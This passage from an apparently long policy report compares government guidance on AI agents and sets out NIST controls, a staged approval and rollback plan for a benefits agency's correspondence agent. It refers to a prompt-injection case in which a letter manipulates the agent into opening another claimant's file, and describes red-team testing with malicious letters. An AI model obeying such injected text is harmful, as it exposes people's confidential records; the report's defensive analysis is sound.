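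The inventory also has to include the contents of each SBOM, so that a search finds LiteLLM or Starlette inside other products. It should record who is responsible for each orchestration server, which version the server runs, whether outsiders can reach it and which credentials it stores. Staff would need all of this within two hours of a KEV listing.

The outbound proxy's logs can help staff find servers that nobody registered. An orchestration layer has to contact a model supplier unless the model runs on the agency's own machines, so the logs will show which computers contact one. Staff can check those computers against the inventory and ask the owner of each unlisted one what it is running.

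## Which uses governments allow and which controls they require

Once the benefits agency has found all its agents, it has to decide which ones it should run. The joint guidance limits agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the correspondence agent. Meanwhile, the White House is urging federal agencies to adopt AI faster.

### How strict the limit is

ASD's ACSC and its partners do not define "low-risk" or "non-sensitive". Elsewhere in their guidance, they assume that some organisations will go beyond such uses. They recommend human approval for high-stakes actions and a phased deployment in which an agent gains access and autonomy when evaluations support this and loses them after failures. They advise caution because security practices, evaluation methods and standards are still immature.

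The limit could therefore be a starting point, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, summarised it as advice to begin in low-risk settings before expanding to more critical ones. But the six agencies wrote "only", not "first", and NIST has yet to finish its security controls for agents. An agency that gives an agent access to case files today is going beyond the six agencies' advice, and should record the decision, the reasons and the name of the official who accepted the risk.

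The six agencies also want organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive work, including reducing or eliminating low-value processes. Suppose a third of the letters the benefits agency receives are from claimants asking why a payment stopped. Printing the reason on the payment notice would make many of those letters unnecessary. Claimants could report a new address through a web form with fixed fields, which an ordinary program can process. No model would read the form, so nobody could use it for prompt injection.

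### The push for faster adoption

The main US policy for civilian agencies is OMB memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), issued on 3 April 2025. It directs agencies to remove unnecessary requirements that slow AI adoption and to appoint Chief AI Officers to promote it. In its *Fact Sheet* (2025), the White House presented this as a break with the previous administration's "risk-averse approach".

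The pressure to adopt AI grew in June 2026. The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, credits the administration with speeding up responsible adoption in government and industry. It also directs agencies to harden federal infrastructure against AI-enabled risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that a presidential memo then urged national security agencies to move faster as well.

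The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Weekly Roundup* (2026) summarises a survey of more than 200 technology executives at civilian and defence agencies. The survey found that 53% of agencies were exploring or planning pilots of agents, and another 15% were implementing or already running them. Respondents consistently said that oversight policies were inadequate. ServiceNow, which sells agents, sponsored the survey, so the adoption figures deserve more caution than the complaint about oversight.

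M-25-21 is binding, unlike the joint guidance, and it restricts some uses. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team reviews. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document these practices. They must safely discontinue any high-impact use that doesn't comply, unless the Chief AI Officer has granted a waiver.

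The correspondence agent may well be high-impact. Vought's list of uses presumed high-impact includes decisions on benefit applications and continued eligibility. An agent that only drafts explanations of past decisions might fall outside the category, but one that changes the bank account for a payment is much closer to it, because a wrong change can cut a claimant off from the money. A caseworker's approval doesn't settle the question, since a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

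Agencies have some room to read the category narrowly. Pre-employment screening is on the same list, yet the government's personnel office said in August that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The benefits agency could make a similar argument for drafts, but it would still have to explain in writing to its Chief AI Officer why the presumption doesn't apply, and publish a summary.

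### Where the two policies meet and conflict

CISA sees no contradiction between the two policies. When it released the joint guidance, its acting director, Nick Andersen, told MeriTalk that CISA was "committed to supporting the US's adoption of AI". The policies have much in common, including testing before deployment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to stop the system.

They also agree on trying simpler solutions. The General Services Administration's *Federal EOA Playbook* (2026), published on 3 June to help agencies cope with smaller workforces, has agencies consider first whether they can eliminate a task, then whether staff can simplify it, and only then whether to automate it. Much of the automation it describes follows fixed rules. M-25-21 doesn't count such software as AI, so automating the address form this way would avoid both the high-impact requirements and the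 joint guidance's limit on agents.

M-25-21 and the joint guidance are harder to reconcile on sensitive data. M-25-21 permits high-impact uses with safeguards, while the joint guidance would keep agents away from them. M-25-21 doesn't require a federal agency to use an agent for any particular job, so the agency can satisfy both by starting with low-risk tasks, but only as long as the agent doesn't open case files.

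Meeting M-25-21's requirements would not make such an agent secure either. None of the required practices limits which files an agent can open or blocks its access to its own logs. The memo's definition of AI risk also leaves out the privacy, security and confidentiality of data that goes into a model, which for the correspondence agent means the letters and case files.

Pilots are another point of conflict. M-25-21 exempts a pilot from the required practices if it is small and short, the Chief AI Officer certifies it, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency applies the practices where practicable. An agency could therefore try an agent on real case files before completing an impact assessment, when it knows least about how the agent behaves. The opt-out would be little help in the mailroom example, because the husband could choose to have the agent read his letter, but nobody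 would ask his former wife whether it may search her file.

The most practical conflict is over staffing, because both policies depend on people to supervise the system and the government has been cutting its workforce. An IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If an agency can't staff the oversight a use requires, the response consistent with both policies is to give the agent less to do.

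The playbook's approach to cutting work could make this worse if managers apply it to approvals. The General Services Administration's finance office abolished second-level reviews that had found no discrepancies, which may have been sensible for financial reports. But a caseworker's review of an agent's requests might also look redundant if the caseworker never refuses one. Before removing that review, managers should plant errors in the requests to check whether the caseworker still reads them.

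### Positions in Singapore, Europe and China

Singapore has two voluntary documents on agentic AI. Its Cyber Security Agency opened a draft *Addendum on Securing Agentic AI* for consultation in October 2025 to supplement its guidelines on securing AI systems. The draft recommends that system owners map an agent's workflow, find the points where an attack could do harm, and choose controls for each stage of the system's life. In January 2026 the country's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks in advance, keep named people accountable, apply technical controls, and inform and train users.

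IMDA treats access to sensitive data as one factor that raises an agent's risk, along with the ability to write as well as read and to take actions that staff cannot reverse. The benefits agency could therefore run its correspondence agent under the Singaporean framework if the safeguards matched the risk.

In August 2025 the French and German cyber security agencies, ANSSI and BSI, published joint design principles for language-model systems, which are also recommendations. The principles apply zero trust, under which no component accepts a request merely because it comes from inside the network. They recommend authenticating and authorising each access, restricting inputs and outputs, sandboxing, monitoring, sharing threat information and training staff. For sensitive data, they rely on least privilege and separation between sessions instead of a general ban. They advise against running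 such systems fully autonomously, without human oversight.

In March 2026, China's national internet emergency centre issued an advisory warning that OpenClaw's weak default settings and broad privileges could let attackers take control of a machine. It advised users to isolate OpenClaw and keep it off the public internet. News reports that month described notices warning government bodies and state-owned companies, including large banks, against installing OpenClaw on office computers. The exact scope and legal force of these notices are unclear because they are known from news reports, not from a published order.

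| Position | Legal force | Could the correspondence agent read case files? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance, May 2026 | Advice | No |
| US memorandum M-25-21, April 2025 | Binding on federal agencies | Yes, with extra safeguards if the use is high-impact |
| Singapore, October 2025 (draft) and January 2026 | Voluntary | Yes, with controls that match the risk |
| France and Germany, August 2025 | Recommendations | Yes, with least privilege and human oversight |
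| China, March 2026 | Public warning, plus reported notices to state bodies | Reportedly not with OpenClaw on an office computer |

The table describes each document as first issued. Singapore's addendum was first issued as a draft. An agency should look for newer versions of these documents before relying on any of them.

A ban on one product is easy to enforce because staff can search for the program, but it does not cover an agent built with LangGraph that has the same access. A limit on tasks covers every product, but somebody has to judge which tasks are sensitive. Under the French and German principles, controls apply to every request, which removes the need for that judgement but requires more engineering.

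### How advice becomes an auditable requirement

Auditors can't check an agency against the phrase "never grant broad access", but US agencies already have a process that turns such advice into tests. A federal information system needs an authorization to operate, which is a senior official's signed decision that its risks are acceptable. Vought kept this requirement for AI and specified that accepting the risk of an AI use doesn't replace the authorization. The benefits agency therefore needs both approval for the use and authorization for the system that carries it out.

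The authorization process draws on NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls. For the correspondence agent it would work like this:

1. Staff rate the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause as low, moderate or high.
2. They start from the baseline, NIST's standard selection of controls, for that level.
3. They adjust the baseline to the system and write the result into its security plan.
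4. An assessor tests whether each control in the plan works.
5. The authorizing official reads the findings and decides whether the system may run, and on what conditions.

An overlay is a set of adjustments for one kind of system, which staff would apply in the third step. It can add controls, remove them or explain what they mean for a new technology. NIST introduced its plan for AI overlays in August 2025, in *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. Two of the five proposed use cases concern agents, one covering single-agent systems and the other multi-agent systems. Digital Health Insights, a health technology site, gives office copilots and coding assistants as examples of single-agent systems, while multi-agent systems coordinate several agents in one workflow. The benefits agency would need the multi-agent overlay because its correspondence agent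 passes address changes to a records agent.

NIST has not yet published even a public draft of either agent overlay. It had hoped to publish a draft for its first use case early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January 2026 it instead published an outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), which covered the general method and predictive AI, the kind that scores or classifies cases. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was last updated on 20 October 2026 and still lists both agent use cases as proposed.

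The new name follows an executive order of 29 September that replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). NIST has not altered its earlier publications, so staff looking for the overlays should search for both the old abbreviation, COSAiS, and the new one, COSIS.

NIST lets organisations adopt as many or as few of its suggestions as they need, so a finished overlay would not bind agencies automatically. A control becomes a requirement once it is in the security plan. The assessor then has to test it, and a failure goes to the official who decides whether the system may run.

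### Four recommendations as existing controls

The benefits agency doesn't have to wait for the overlay, because SP 800-53 already has controls that match four recommendations from the joint guidance. The table lists these matches, and its third column gives the lowest baseline that includes each control.

| Recommendation | Existing control | Lowest baseline | Test for the correspondence agent |
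|---|---|---|---|
| Limit each agent to the privileges its task needs | AC-6, Least Privilege | Moderate | While it handles a letter about case 4471, request case 5530. The request must fail. |
| Authenticate calls between agents and services | IA-9, Service Identification and Authentication | None | Contact the records agent with a certificate that is not in the registry. The connection must fail. |
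| Restrict tools to approved ones and approved versions | CM-7(5), Authorized Software: Allow-by-Exception | Moderate | Call an unapproved version of the email tool. The call must fail. |
| Be able to return to a version known to be good | CM-2(3), Retention of Previous Configurations | Moderate | Restore the last approved version and repeat the other three tests on it. |

IA-9 shows why an overlay would be useful. No baseline includes it, so even for a high-impact system, the standard selection would not specifically require an agency to make its agents identify themselves to each other. The benefits agency has to add the control itself.

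The other controls need some interpretation. CM-7(5) covers programs that run on the agency's system, so a supplier could argue that it excludes hosted tools because they run elsewhere. The security plan should state that the approved list includes every tool the orchestration layer can call, wherever it runs. For CM-2(3), the saved configuration has to include the agent's instructions, tool descriptions and model version as well as the software, because restoring old code with new instructions might not restore the old behaviour.

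Prompt injection fits the catalogue less well. SI-10, Information Input Validation, requires a system to check that inputs are valid. An assessor who found a working input filter could mark SI-10 as satisfied even though the husband's letter still manipulated the model. The test for AC-6 is therefore more important for this attack.

### A phased approval for the correspondence agent

The benefits agency could introduce the agent in four stages. Each row gives the evidence officials should have before a stage begins and the event that should end it.

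| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed first | Event that triggers rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test environment | Process invented letters and files | A month's count of letters by type, showing which work a form or a clearer notice can't remove | A test request gets past the decision service |
| 2. General enquiries | Draft answers from the agency's public web pages, with no access to case files | The four control tests succeed, and staff have restored an earlier version in a drill | A draft contains personal information |
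| 3. Replies about a case | Open the sender's file and draft a reply for a caseworker to send | Three months without a rollback in stage 2, an independently reviewed impact assessment, approval of the use, and an authorization that covers case files | The agent opens any file that doesn't belong to the verified sender |
| 4. Address changes | Ask the records agent to save a new address after staff have confirmed it | Caseworkers catch planted errors in stage 3, and a cancelled request stops in every agent | The database saves an address without a valid confirmation |

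The three-month period is a suggestion, since the joint guidance sets no minimum. No stage includes bank details, because a web form with a telephone check can handle them without a model.

Stage 2 comes closest to the joint guidance's limit, though people will include personal details in general enquiries. An ordinary program can check messages for case numbers and similar details, and send any that contain them to a caseworker before the model reads them. The program will miss some, so the agent in this stage should have no long-term memory where those details could be stored.

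Officials need the strongest evidence for Stage 3, where the agency goes beyond the joint guidance. Two kinds of test can supply it. Staff can send realistic malicious letters to the agent and count how many succeed. Even if 300 letters all fail, the true success rate could be about 1%, and higher for letters unlike the ones tested. Staff can also leave out the model and send the tool-execution code the requests a completely manipulated model might make. This second test shows whether the case files stay protected when the model fails, so approval should depend mainly on it.

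If a supplier runs the agent, agency staff may not be able to reach that code. Vought allows such agencies to test a service by sending it queries and observing the outputs. This method is enough for the first kind of test but not the second, which is a reason to keep the decision service on the agency's own machines.

A change to the system can also invalidate earlier evidence. Under M-25-21, an update counts as a significant modification if it alters the AI's impact so much that earlier evaluations become misleading. A new model, a new tool or a wider group of users could have this effect. The agency should send the changed agent back to stage 1 and keep the approved version in service meanwhile. With a hosted model, the agency's ability to do this depends on the notice and rollback terms in the supplier's contract.

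### What rollback involves

Reinstalling the previous software is only part of a rollback. Suppose the agent opens the former wife's file in stage 3:

1. The decision service withdraws access to case files at once, without waiting for a manager, and the token service cancels the agent's tokens.
2. The orchestration layer holds all unsent drafts and cancels requests that other agents have not finished.
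3. Staff restore the last approved configuration and set aside every memory the agent has saved since the first suspicious letter.
4. Investigators use the logs to find other files the agent opened in the same way. They can't recall a reply that has already gone out, so the agency may have to warn the woman that her address is no longer secret.
5. The agent returns to general enquiries until staff have fixed the permission rule and repeated the tests.

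Caseworkers have to answer the letters in the meantime. If 20 caseworkers each handle 40 letters a day with the agent's help but only 15 without it, the agency would fall behind by 500 letters a day, or 5,000 in two working weeks. The backlog would grow faster if the agency had also cut staff because of the agent. The General Services Administration's finance office, for example, went from 450 to 343 positions over two years while it eliminated and automated work.

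A manager facing that backlog has a strong reason to decide that one wrongly opened file doesn't justify a rollback. The agency should therefore set the rollback triggers before each stage begins and have software act on them where it can. It should also give the agent no more letters than the remaining caseworkers could take back, perhaps with overtime or help from another office.
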